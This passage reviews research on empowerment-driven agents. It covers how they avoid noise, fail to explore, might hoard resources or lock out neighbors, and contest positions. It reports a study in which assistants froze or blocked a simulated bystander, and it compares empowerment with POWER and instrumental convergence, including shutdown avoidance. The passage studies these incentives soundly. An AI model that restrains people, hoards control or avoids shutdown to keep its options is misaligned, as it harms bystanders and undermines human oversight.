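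This preference can leave the agent less prepared. Suppose a task will require one of the four results, each equally likely, and the agent gets one attempt. If the first place offers only two of those results, the agent succeeds there 50 percent of the time. In the noisy place it succeeds 62.5 percent of the time, although its empowerment there is less than half as high.

### A neighbor that turns at random

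An earlier shortcut for continuous worlds assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. Salge and colleagues instead estimated the noise separately for each state. Their program simulates many action sequences from a state, fits a linear formula that predicts the final sensor readings from the actions, and treats the remaining variation as noise.

The simulated world was an open plane with two discs, each 15 centimeters in radius. At each step, a moving disc could turn by up to 45 degrees and then accelerated in the direction it faced. Discs that touched pushed each other apart without damage. The first disc, the agent, started at various points heading northeast, and the second started at a fixed point facing southwest. The second disc turned at random in one version, moved in a straight line that the agent could predict in another, and was a fixed obstacle in a third.

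For each starting point, Salge and colleagues ran all 625 sequences of four turns, with five options for each turn, and repeated each sequence ten times. The sensor reading was the agent's own final position and velocity.

The noise a neighbor added depended on its behavior as well as its distance. Where the discs couldn't meet within four steps, empowerment was the same at every starting point. With a random neighbor, empowerment dropped where a collision was possible but not certain, because the neighbor's turns then affected whether the agent bounced off course. With a predictable or fixed neighbor, the drop was much smaller, since the neighbor could block some locations but added no noise. When the discs overlapped at the start, some positions had higher empowerment than open space, because the discs pushed each other apart and the extra speed let the agent reach more places.

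Salge and colleagues then let the agent choose its turns greedily. Most of the agent's paths led to a collision when the neighbor moved in a straight line, but only three did when the neighbor turned at random.

The agent was therefore avoiding unpredictability rather than collisions. If collisions had broken its motors, it would have avoided both neighbors. Salge and colleagues suggest that a designer could make the agent strictly avoid collisions by having its model falsely predict that they break its motors. They acknowledge that an algorithm built to avoid obstacles would work better.

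### Ignorance mistaken for noise

The linear formula can count control as noise. When the neighbor was predictable, all ten repeats of a sequence ended the same way, so any remaining "noise" was influence that a linear formula can't capture. In an extreme case, the sensor reads the square of the action, and the actions are spread evenly around zero. The formula then gives an influence of zero, even though the action fully determines the reading.

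An agent with a poor model of its world makes the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. In their block-world paper, Salge and colleagues describe a region that looks noisy only because the agent hasn't explored it enough. The agent stays away, so it never collects the observations that would correct its model. Salge and colleagues' introduction to empowerment notes that the measure was not designed for exploration. An agent that knows little about its world has no reason to learn more if its current state scores well.

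In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) tested an agent in a grid world with walls, deadly lava and slippery ice, where moves had random results. The agent learned a model of the world while acting and received its estimated one-step empowerment as a reward. It stayed in its starting state for 10,000 steps instead of exploring.

The learning formula suggests how an agent can get stuck. At first, the model treats every outcome of every action as equally likely, so all states have zero empowerment. Suppose there are 100 states, and the agent's first action is to bump into a wall, which leaves it where it was. The formula gives so much weight to experience that the model now predicts this result with 99 percent probability. The predicted outcomes of the other actions are still spread evenly over all 100 states, so the bump can be distinguished from them. The starting state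 now has about 0.92 bits of empowerment and every other state still has zero, so an agent that maximizes its long-run reward will keep bumping into the wall, however far ahead it plans.

A second agent, which learned its model from images, explored the corner room where it started. It never got through the narrow exit between the walls and the lava when empowerment was its only reward.

Salge and colleagues speculate that a longer horizon could make it worthwhile to approach an unpredictable neighbor, because the agent might learn to predict it and have more control in later encounters. But a longer horizon is not enough on its own, because the usual empowerment calculation applies the agent's current model to every step, so a neighbor that is unpredictable now stays unpredictable. To see any benefit in studying the neighbor, the agent would also have to model its own learning.

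### Noise mistaken for control

An estimate can also be too high. Suppose every action makes the agent jump to one of nine cells at random. The landing cell provides no information about the action, so the agent's empowerment is zero. But counting the possible landing cells gives log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, the same as if the agent had nine actions that each always led to a different cell. Salge and colleagues could count outcomes in the block world only because nothing in it happened at random.

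A learning agent can make this error without deliberately counting outcomes. If it tries each of nine such actions once, it lands on about six different cells on average. If it then assumes that each action always leads to the cell it landed on, it estimates its empowerment at about 2.5 bits. Even after ten tries of each action, an estimate based on the raw frequencies is more than half a bit too high on average.

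The same noisy place can therefore look useless or full of options, depending on how the agent handles scarce data. An agent that assumes all outcomes are equally likely until it learns otherwise will tend to avoid it, while one that trusts its first few results may approach it.

Exact empowerment has neither problem. As Tiomkin and colleagues emphasize, it measures intentional control and excludes variety that comes from randomness. It does include the choice of whether to take a gamble. For example, an agent that can either stay put or jump to a random one of eight neighboring cells has 1 bit of empowerment, because it controls whether it jumps but not where it lands.

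### A room where actions do nothing

A curious agent that is rewarded for prediction errors may watch a television showing static forever, because the picture never becomes predictable. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem. Belikov points out that a prediction-error reward increases with H(S′ | s, a), the uncertainty about the next state once the agent has chosen an action, while empowerment subtracts the same term.

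Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues built a room with the same problem. In one of their four rooms, every action moved the agent to a random neighboring cell or left it where it was, with equal probability. The maximum occupancy agent's reward also includes the uncertainty of the next state, weighted by β. These are the one-step scores in the middle of a normal room and in the middle of the noisy one, for an agent that uses all nine actions equally, with α = 1:

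| What the agent maximizes | Normal room (bits) | Noisy room (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 3.17 | 0 |
| Prediction error, once the agent has learned the rules | 0 | 3.17 |
| Occupancy, β = 0 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Occupancy, β = 0.3 | 3.17 | 4.12 |
| Occupancy, β = −1 | 3.17 | 0 |

In the experiment, the occupancy agent spent more time in the noisy room as β increased. It spent less time there as the discount factor γ increased, because a farsighted agent gives more weight to the difficulty of reaching food from a room it can't control. The room could attract or repel an agent with a positive β, depending on γ.

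Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues did not run the empowerment maximizer in this arena, or the occupancy agent with β = −1 that they use to approximate empowerment. Judging by the scores, an empowerment maximizer with an accurate model would stay out of the noisy room. If it started in the middle of that room, it couldn't choose to leave, because none of its immediate actions would make a difference. It would wander until chance brought it near the door.

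### Is avoiding noise just caution?

Noise is often dangerous, so an agent that avoids it may simply be prudent. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that even occupancy agents with β = 0, which neither gain nor lose reward for noise itself, avoided noise when it could kill them. In their pole-balancing task, they made actions fail at random on the right half of the track. The more often actions failed there, the less time the agent spent on that side. In the ice and lava world, Mantiuk and colleagues rewarded one agent for information gain, which is the improvement in its model. That agent explored the most, but it kept testing the ice and often slid into the lava, while the agent that maximized empowerment never died.

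People also dislike having no control. Salge and colleagues cite psychological research on "learned helplessness", which suggests that people learn to avoid situations where their actions seem to have random effects or no effect.

But empowerment is a poor measure of danger. Harmless noise lowers it, while predictable harm lowers it only if the harm takes away some of the agent's own options. The agent avoided the random disc even though the disc could not damage it. It had no such reason to avoid the disc that moved in a straight line, so if that disc had been a pedestrian, the agent's avoidance of unpredictable objects would not have protected them.

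In the same paper, Salge and colleagues speculate that an agent on Oxford Street, a crowded shopping street in London, could safely move closer to people whose movements it understood. In their own simulation, though, the agent usually hit the neighbor it could predict, because better prediction removed its reason to avoid a collision even while making one easier to avoid.

Salge and colleagues consider a robot that follows a person around. People are hard to predict, so a robot that maximized only its own empowerment would tend to keep its distance from the person it was supposed to assist. Salge and colleagues therefore propose adding empowerment to the robot's main task. For example, empowerment could help the robot choose a waiting place from which it can move off quickly without crossing anyone's path.

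### Rewarding what the agent learns

One way to make an agent explore is to reward increases in empowerment instead of high empowerment. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) argues that learning an accurate causal model necessarily increases an agent's empowerment, and that increasing its empowerment leads to a better model.

Suppose an agent finds a panel of four untried buttons. As it learns what they do, its estimated empowerment rises from zero to 2 bits, and it receives a reward for the increase. The panel then gives no more reward, so the agent has a reason to move on. A random jump might look controllable at first, but the estimate would fall back to zero with more data. If decreases count against the agent, it would end up with no net reward from the jump.

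However, a better model doesn't always mean more control. Learning that a lever is broken improves the agent's model but lowers its estimate of its own empowerment, and learning to predict the planets' motion gives it no control over them. According to *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), the theoretical relation between empowerment and rewards for improving a model is unclear, and it is an open problem to train representations for surprise-based exploration that irreducible noise won't mislead.

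Rewards for learning can also go wrong, depending on what the agent learns about. Belikov points out that an agent gets little reward from noise if it is rewarded only for improving its model of how the world works. But if it is rewarded for any information about the world's current state, each roll of a fair die earns it log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, and it can keep rolling forever. He also describes a workaround for agents that seek novelty or surprise. A network learns to predict the agent's action from the states before and after it, and the agent looks for novelty only in the features this network uses. Those features mostly leave out things the agent can't affect, such as static on a screen.

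Mantiuk and colleagues tried adding information gain to empowerment. The resulting agent explored most of the ice and lava world, avoided uncontrollable cells once it recognized them, and discovered more states per death than the agent rewarded only for information gain. The benefit was smaller for the agent that learned from images.

Empowerment may already encourage some exploration. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) recounts a dispute about this. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, suggested in 2010 that empowerment gives an agent no reason to improve its model. Others later speculated that it does, because an agent needs an accurate model to control what it senses.

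Massari and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds where agents received a task reward only on reaching a goal. One agent also got a bonus for novelty. Another got a bonus inspired by empowerment, based on how much knowing its last action helped a network to predict its next view. They ran each agent ten times per task:

- In a world with three connected rooms, the novelty agent needed 330,000 steps on average to master the task, the empowerment-inspired agent 670,000, and an agent with no bonus 6.7 million.
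- When the agent had to fetch a key from behind one door to open another, the empowerment-inspired agent was fastest, with 210,000 steps compared with 250,000 for no bonus and 280,000 for novelty.
- In a third task, also with a key and a locked door, the differences were not statistically significant.

These agents had a task as well as an empowerment-inspired bonus, and the bonus rewarded the control they exercised rather than the control they could have. The results therefore don't contradict the finding that an agent driven only by potential empowerment can stay where it starts.

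*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by estimating empowerment from recordings of earlier behavior, before the agent starts exploring. A bonus based on these estimates improved exploration in later goal-reaching tasks. The agent starts with some knowledge, but the estimates depend on what the recordings cover. The method penalizes actions that differ from the recorded ones, so it may miss forms of control that nobody has tried.

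### From avoiding neighbors to constraining them

An agent that loses empowerment because of an unpredictable neighbor could also regain it by making the neighbor predictable. Suppose a neighbor causes all the noise in the place where the agent has four half-reliable actions. Locking the neighbor in a room would raise the agent's empowerment from 0.45 bits to 2, provided the agent kept its four actions. A greedy agent that could lock the neighbor up would do it if no other available action scored higher.

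This is a prediction. In the disc simulation, a fixed neighbor reduced the agent's empowerment less than a random one did, which fits the argument. But the agent could only turn, so the experiment can't show whether it would have held the neighbor still if it could. In another experiment, a simulated assistant did freeze a bystander. Belikov likewise expects other agents to reduce an agent's control by disturbing its surroundings, but notes that this effect can disappear if they behave regularly or submissively.

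The agent could also deal with the noise without restraining the neighbor. It could learn to predict the neighbor, but the usual score doesn't count future learning, whereas locking a door can raise the score within a few steps. It could also move away, as the disc did. In open space, this restores the agent's full empowerment and may be easier than restraining anyone. Restraint becomes more attractive when the agent has nowhere equally good to go, or when the neighbor occupies the place with the most options.

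## Several agents, scarce resources and contested positions

An agent that gains by restraining a neighbor might also gain by taking what the neighbor needs. Klyubin and colleagues recommended that someone who doesn't know what to do seek higher status and more power, money and control, much of which is available only at someone else's expense. Whether an empowerment maximizer would hoard (acquire or keep more than it uses) depends on how much each additional item increases its empowerment.

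### What one more item is worth

Suppose the agent can switch a lamp on or off. One lamp gives it two outcomes, or 1 bit. Two independent lamps give it four outcomes, and ten give it 1,024. With k lamps,

empowerment = log₂ 2ᵏ = k bits

as long as the agent has time to set all of them. The hundredth lamp adds as much as the first, whereas economists usually assume that each extra unit of a good is worth less to its owner than the one before. The agent also gets this credit without ever touching a switch.

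Each additional unit of the same resource adds less empowerment than the one before. Suppose an agent has m coins, can spend any number of them within its horizon, and senses only how many are left. It then has m + 1 possible outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit with one coin, 2 bits with three and 3 bits with seven. Spending one of the seven would reduce its empowerment to 2.81 bits. A greedy agent therefore keeps all seven unless a purchase adds more outcomes than the coin did.

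An agent's empowerment depends on what it can reach, regardless of who owns it. An agent standing among ten lamps has 10 bits of empowerment whether the lamps are its own or a stranger's. It has a reason to carry them off only if it would lose access to them when it moved away, or if somebody else might interfere with them.

### Where the incentive runs out

An agent with four actions and a horizon of three steps has only 4³ = 64 action sequences, so its empowerment can't exceed 6 bits, however many lamps surround it. To control six lamps fully, it would have to set two with every action.

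A more ordinary agent reaches its limit sooner. Suppose it stands in a long row of cells and can step left, step right, wait, or flip the switch in its own cell if there is one. It senses its position and the state of every switch. These are its scores over three steps, with the switches in adjacent cells centered on the agent:

| Switches in the row | Distinct outcomes | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
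| 0 | 7 | 2.81 |
| 1 | 12 | 3.58 |
| 3 | 20 | 4.32 |
| 5 | 22 | 4.46 |
| 7 or more | 22 | 4.46 |

The first switch adds 0.78 bits, and the fourth and fifth together add only 0.14. Any others add nothing, because the agent can't reach and flip them in three steps. Similarly, if the agent can spend only one coin per step, a fourth coin adds nothing over a three-step horizon.

Additional items can become valuable again if the horizon grows or if each item adds a new action. Suppose the agent has a remote control with a separate button for every switch. In three steps it can flip any set of zero to three switches. Ten switches then allow 176 arrangements (7.46 bits), 20 allow 1,351 (10.40 bits) and 40 allow 10,701 (13.39 bits). The score rises with every added switch, but the 11th adds 0.40 bits and the 41st only 0.11.

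This suggests that an empowerment maximizer would collect different tools rather than spare copies of the same one. Once it reached its ceiling, it would have no reason to acquire anything else. Salge and colleagues call the extreme case the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can do and know everything finds no state better than another. But the agent would also have no reason to give its surplus away, and below the ceiling it would lose empowerment by doing so. The ceiling therefore limits how much the agent hoards, but the agent could still keep things it doesn't use, such as three coins it will never spend.

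### Sharing and excluding

If a neighbor can reach the same lamps, the agent has less control over them. Suppose the neighbor flips each lamp one time in ten after the agent has set it. Each lamp then gives the agent 0.53 bits of empowerment instead of 1, and ten lamps give it 5.3 bits instead of 10. Locking the neighbor out would add 4.7 bits, more than the agent would gain from eight more shared lamps, and the calculation doesn't include what the neighbor would lose.

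Belikov expects that when agents compete for resources, each will either keep finding new places where it has a lot of control or defend its old one. He also suggests agents might divide the territory, each keeping one toy and leaving the other alone. He counts this as a failure, because he had hoped competition would stop agents from spending all their time on a toy. He thinks agents that maximize their own empowerment may compete, dominate one another or not communicate, and may possibly cooperate. He bases this on analogies with biology and has not tested it.

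Whether such a division would last depends on the horizon. Suppose the toys are two switches with 100 settings each, and each switch is worth 6.64 bits to an agent that can reach it. If the second switch is too far to reach within the horizon, it adds nothing, and each agent loses nothing by leaving the other's switch alone. If the two are side by side and the horizon is two steps, having both is worth 13.29 bits, so an agent with one switch has a reason to take the other.

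Positions can be contested in a similar way. Two agents, A and B, share the 11-cell corridor, with cells numbered 1 to 11, and can't pass each other. Each has a horizon of five steps and treats the other as a fixed obstacle. When B is in cell 9, A can reach cells 1 to 8 from either cell 3 or cell 6. Both positions give A 3 bits of empowerment, so it is indifferent between them. But B has 3 bits when A is in cell 3 and only 2.32 when A is in cell 6, because A then confines it to five cells.

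When A stands in cell 3, both agents also count the five empty cells between them as places they could go. They can't both use all of those options, so adding their separate scores overstates what the pair can do.

### A thousand agents on a grid

*Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2007) simulated 1,000 agents that each maximized their own one-step empowerment. The agents moved on a 100-by-100 grid whose edges wrapped around, and each cell could hold only one agent. Each agent sensed only how many others were in the 7-by-7 square around it.

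With this sensor, an agent alone in open space has zero empowerment because the count stays the same wherever it steps. An agent with neighbors on every side also has zero empowerment because it can't move. The program recorded how actions changed the count over a million moves, calculated the empowerment of each sensor reading, and had every agent move toward the reachable reading with the highest empowerment. The new behavior changed the statistics, which in turn changed the behavior.

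The agents formed dense clusters. Some had a ring of other agents around them, and some pulsed between high and low density. Empowerment sometimes rose steeply as a structure took shape. The structures were always only temporarily stable, and new rules of behavior eventually led to different ones.

The agents could only occupy cells. They had nothing to collect, and with a one-step horizon they could not have gained from stockpiling. The statistics pool all 1,000 agents, so they don't show whether some gained at the expense of others.

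A smaller experiment in the same paper is more relevant to contested positions. Two agents with L-shaped bodies shared an 8-by-8 grid and blocked each other when they would have overlapped. Larger bodies caused more collisions, which up to a point raised the agents' empowerment, provided they could sense something about each other's position. Neither collisions nor this information raised empowerment alone. This is probably because an agent that blocks another affects where the other ends up, and that influence counts if the blocking agent can sense the result, much like pushing a visible box. An empowerment maximizer may therefore gain by getting in someone's way. However, the two agents did not choose their moves to exploit this, and their empowerment scores were all below 0.02 bits.

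### What coordination adds

Agents that try to enter the same cell can lose control by acting independently. *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) calculates how much control two agents in a row of cells jointly have in one step. Each agent can move left, move right or stay. If both try to enter the same empty cell, one of them gets it at random.

| Starting positions | Combined control without coordination (bits) | With coordination (bits) |
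|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2.5 | 2.58 |
| One empty cell between them | 2.92 | 3 |
| Two empty cells between them | 3.17 | 3.17 |

With one empty cell between them, the two agents have nine combinations of moves but only eight possible outcomes. If both go for the middle cell, the result is one that another combination would have produced reliably. They reach 3 bits by never making that pair of moves, which requires some shared signal. With two empty cells between them, they can't collide and have nothing to coordinate. When Capdepuy and colleagues removed the option of staying put, coordination made no difference at any of these distances.

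The gain in this example is small. In a numerical search of more abstract cases, Capdepuy and colleagues found none in which coordination more than doubled the pair's combined control. They expect agents with drives such as empowerment to coordinate spontaneously or to move to places where they don't interfere with each other, although some worlds have no such places. The calculations don't show that selfish agents would do either, because they are about combined control and a selfish agent maximizes only its own.

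Another example from the paper shows why. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. If they choose the same number, that number is the result. Otherwise the result is random. If both choose at random, each has 0.19 bits of control over the result. If one always chooses 0, the other can have 0.32 bits. A shared signal would let them take turns giving way, but each would then average only 0.16 bits, less than the 0.19 they have when both choose at random. An agent that could make the other always choose the same number would have 0.32 bits at every step.

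Salge and colleagues review this work and compare the possible outcomes to those in game theory. In some situations, one agent can gain empowerment only if another loses it. In others, selfish maximization leaves every agent with high empowerment, or the agents settle into something like an equilibrium. Salge and colleagues knew of no complete classification of which situations lead to which outcome.

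### An assistant that gets in a bystander's way

The closest measurement of harm to third parties comes from an agent that maximizes someone else's empowerment rather than its own. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to maximize the effective empowerment of a simulated user. A simulated bystander pursued its own goals in the same space, but its empowerment did not affect the assistant's reward.

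The Disempower-Grid test suite generates 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, earn a point and receive a new goal elsewhere. The suite places boxes next to the user at the start, which gives the assistant something to help with. The assistant that maximizes empowerment doesn't know either person's goal.

Yang and colleagues measured empowerment over three steps. Their definition covers all three of a person's actions, but their estimation program varies only the first and chooses the other two at random, so the person's own later moves count as noise. The program also gives everyone else random actions.

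They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment over an episode than it would have had with an assistant that acted at random. They tested four kinds of assistant on 100 layouts each. For comparison, they also trained assistants to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered:

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
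|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only for the assistants that could move boxes from a distance. Yang and colleagues suggest that an empowerment maximizer with this ability has more ways to help the user, and so is less likely to harm the bystander by accident.

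These rates count any drop in the bystander's empowerment, however small, so an assistant that raised and lowered it equally often would score 50 percent. Only the 96 percent rate is therefore clear evidence of a general tendency to harm bystanders. In about seven layouts out of ten, the two empowerment maximizers that moved boxes from a distance left the bystander at least as well off as the random assistant did. But a random assistant moves boxes aimlessly, and one that could freeze the bystander would presumably do so sometimes, which makes the comparison less demanding.

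Yang and colleagues also proved a theorem about actions that help the user but reduce a bystander's empowerment by at least some fixed amount. If the assistant takes such actions often enough for the total loss to exceed the bystander's other gains, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. This is little more than adding up gains and losses. It explains why the same layout can give different results under different objectives, but it doesn't predict how often an assistant will choose such actions.

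In a run from one of the layouts with the most disempowerment, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them. It pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode, while the bystander kept trying to reach it. This happened when the assistant maximized the user's empowerment but not when it inferred the user's goal. The assistant did not know where the bystander's goal was, and its own position affected its score only through the effect on the user.

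An assistant that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way, though not in every training run. In a third layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and an assistant that could have moved the box from a distance harmed the bystander by leaving it there.

### Why the empowerment maximizer froze the bystander less

The goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the bystander's movements acted as noise that interfered with the user's progress, and that freezing it removed the noise. They think the empowerment maximizer had less reason to do the same because it already calculated its score as if the bystander would move at random.

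This explanation also assumes that the simulated bystander kept moving in the calculation even after the real one was frozen. An assistant whose forecast took the freeze into account might have an incentive to freeze bystanders near the user, because a neighbor that moves at random lowers empowerment and freezing it should raise the user's score. The low rate of 27 percent may therefore depend on how Yang and colleagues estimated empowerment, and it would be risky to expect the same from every empowerment maximizer.

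Another difference from this assistant is that an agent maximizing its own empowerment would have to consider how standing still on somebody's goal affected its own options. In the middle of an open room, this might not reduce them, but in a corner the agent would have a reason to leave. The assistant's behavior shows how an objective that leaves bystanders out can harm them, but not which positions a self-empowering agent would occupy.

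### Adding the bystander to the objective

The obvious remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment too. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize joint empowerment, the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. *Empowerment as a Generic Utility Function for Agents* had proposed a related idea, "team empowerment", for cooperating players in a simple sports simulation.

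The researchers tested joint empowerment on 110 layouts in which a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. The original assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, a much higher rate than on the random grids. Joint empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached its goals more often. The user earned significantly less reward than with the original assistant, but in the one layout they show in detail, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

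Maximizing the sum of people's empowerment doesn't protect each person separately. If an action gives the user 1 bit and takes 0.9 bits from the bystander, the total rises, so an assistant maximizing the sum should still take it. Giving the bystander more weight would prevent this trade, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no set of weights is objectively correct. The assistant also has to know what actions each bystander can take, which gets harder as bystanders are added.

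Agents that each maximize their own empowerment would not adopt this objective by themselves. A designer would have to build it in, and the agents would then no longer be maximizing only their own control. Belikov similarly points out that a group's joint empowerment does not automatically rise when every member pursues its own.

### Has anyone seen an agent hoard?

None of these experiments shows an agent that maximizes its own empowerment acquiring more than it could use. In other simulations, empowerment-maximizing agents competed for a scarce resource, and their behavior was greedy, sparing or mixed, depending on what each agent assumed about its competitors. This is evidence that maximizing empowerment can make an agent greedy, but taking a scarce resource to survive is different from hoarding it.

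The block-world and Crafter experiments don't settle the question either. Agents with ordinary goals also gather resources, so an experiment would have to count the resources an agent holds but never uses.

Examples of agents holding a position are easier to find. The agent at the top of its stairs and the one in the middle of a room both stayed there, but neither had a rival for its position. These cases therefore don't show whether an empowerment maximizer would defend a position or give it up.

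The calculation with the row of switches suggests a test. Researchers could give an agent more portable items than it can use within its horizon, somewhere to store them, and a second agent that needs them. If the first agent maximizes exact empowerment with a fixed set of actions, it should stop seeking new items once its empowerment reaches its ceiling, and a longer horizon should make it collect more. It should also lock its store when the second agent is unpredictable, but have less reason to when it can predict what the second agent will take.

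## The same choices scored by empowerment and by POWER

Many researchers expect capable agents with ordinary goals to gather resources, keep their options open and avoid being switched off. An empowerment maximizer may do the same things, but it seeks options for their own sake rather than as a means to a goal. POWER, a measure that averages over many possible goals, makes it possible to compare the two kinds of agent on the same choices.

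### Means that suit almost any goal

Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, a thesis called instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the means usually proposed: survival, resources, information, better thinking, keeping options open, and protecting one's current goals from change. A robot can't fetch coffee or make paperclips after somebody destroys it, so a robot with either goal has a reason to survive, even if it doesn't value survival itself.

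Tarsney suggests that many, if not all, of these means are forms of power. Testing this requires a definition of power that doesn't depend on any particular goal.

### How POWER works

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state. To score a state, they draw reward functions at random, work out how well a perfect planner could do from that state under each one, and take the average:

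POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average over R of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the largest discounted sum of rewards the agent can collect starting from s, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't affect the state it is already in. The fraction in front turns the sum into an average per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent stuck in one state forever gets that state's reward, which averages 0.5. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in forever gets the higher of the two rewards, which averages 0.67.

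POWER is a measure for an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal. In Turner and colleagues' theory, each agent maximizes its own reward function rather than POWER.

### One choice, two scores

Now suppose the agent must choose among k end states and will stay in the one it picks. The starting state's empowerment is log₂ k. With independent uniform rewards, its POWER is k/(k + 1), the average of the best of k draws. The discount factor cancels out because every end state is one step away. If the distances varied, the POWER formula would hold only as γ approached 1.

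| End states the agent can choose from | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 3.17 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 6.63 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 9.96 |

Both scores rise with every added option, so an agent choosing between two starting states would pick the same one by either measure. But POWER levels off just below 1, while empowerment rises by 1 bit each time the number of options doubles. Ten lamps have 1,024 possible arrangements, which give a POWER of 0.999 if each arrangement has its own reward. An eleventh lamp adds 0.0005 to POWER and 1 bit to empowerment.

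The difference affects what the agent chooses when one option is a gamble. Suppose it can have nine end states for certain, or toss a coin that leaves it with either one or 99. Average POWER is 0.745 for the coin toss and 0.90 for the certain nine. Average empowerment is 3.31 bits for the coin toss and 3.17 for the certain nine. An agent that maximized expected empowerment would toss the coin, although most of the extra options would add little to its chance of finding a good outcome.

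How quickly POWER levels off depends on the goals. If each state has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, POWER is 0.001 with one end state, 0.009 with nine and 0.094 with 99. With these goals, POWER rises almost in proportion to the number of end states, and the coin toss scores more than five times as high as the certain nine. An agent whose goal is hard to satisfy can therefore have a stronger reason to accumulate options than an empowerment maximizer.

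### Counting the goals that favor more options

In some environments, more goals favor keeping options open than favor giving them up. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose a goal assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in some order. Death is worth 10 in two of the six possible orders, and a piece of fruit is worth 10 in the other four, so twice as many of these goals favor going right.

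Turner and colleagues prove a general result for agents that plan perfectly in a world with finitely many states. The agent can observe the whole state. At a fork in such a world, two conditions are enough:

- The larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one. For every way of acting in the smaller branch, they record how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting less. Swapping the labels of some states must turn all these records into records available in the larger branch.
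- The agent can reach the states in either branch only by entering that branch now.

For any reward function and discount factor, entering the larger branch is then optimal under at least as many permutations of the rewards as entering the smaller one is.

Few environments match this neatly, so Turner and colleagues prove another theorem for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Rewards collected along the way don't affect that average, so only the states or cycles where the agent can settle have to match, and the sets being compared must not overlap with the agent's other places to settle. This theorem applies to more environments, but it predicts only where the agent will end up. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can still make the matching condition hard to meet.

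"Most goals" in these theorems refers to a count of permutations, not to the goals designers are likely to choose. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they also think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Turner and Tadepalli later showed that the agent doesn't have to plan perfectly, as long as its decision procedure is "retargetable", meaning that permuting its settings can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. If n different permutations do this for every setting that leads to the smaller set, at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller. Their example of an agent that isn't retargetable is one that always picks the same outcome, whatever its settings.

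An empowerment maximizer has no reward function to permute. In the Pac-Man example it always goes right, because two kinds of fruit give it 1 bit of empowerment and death gives it zero. This satisfies Turner and Tadepalli's condition trivially, so their theorem adds nothing to what we can already predict from the empowerment scores. In other worlds, the branch with fewer outcomes has higher empowerment, for example when two reliable actions give more empowerment than four noisy ones. In those worlds the agent resembles the stubborn agent, and the theorem doesn't apply.

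However, a designer can change the agent's sensor. Suppose the sensor gives the same reading for two of the three Pac-Man outcomes. If those two are the cherry and the apple, going left and going right both score zero. If they are death and one of the fruits, going right scores 1 bit and going left scores zero. Going right therefore scores higher with two of the three possible sensors and ties with the third.

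### Worlds that the two measures rank differently

The main example in Turner and colleagues' paper is a fork with three branches. The agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Each room has two spots, and the agent can move back and forth between them. In the right room it can also stay in either spot. In the left room it can stay only in the lower one, and must leave the upper one as soon as it arrives. These are the scores for an agent that has reached the lower spot in either room, or has shut down:

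| Where the agent is | POWER as γ approaches 1 | Empowerment at every horizon (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.50 | 0 |
| Left room | 0.58 | 1 |
| Right room | 0.67 | 1 |

Empowerment is equal in the two rooms because in each the agent can be in either of two spots after any number of steps. An agent that wants to stay in the upper spot is worse off in the left room, where it can be there only half the time, and POWER accounts for this.

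Turner and colleagues also compare the measures on small graphs where they think empowerment gives the wrong answer. In one graph, a state's n-step empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon grows. A junction with three side rooms has the same problem if the agent must move at every step. From the junction, the agent can be in any of three rooms after an odd number of steps (1.58 bits) but only back at the junction after an even number (0 bits). From a side room, the scores are the other way around. Adding one step to the horizon therefore reverses the agent's preference. POWER approaches 0.625 in both places as γ approaches 1.

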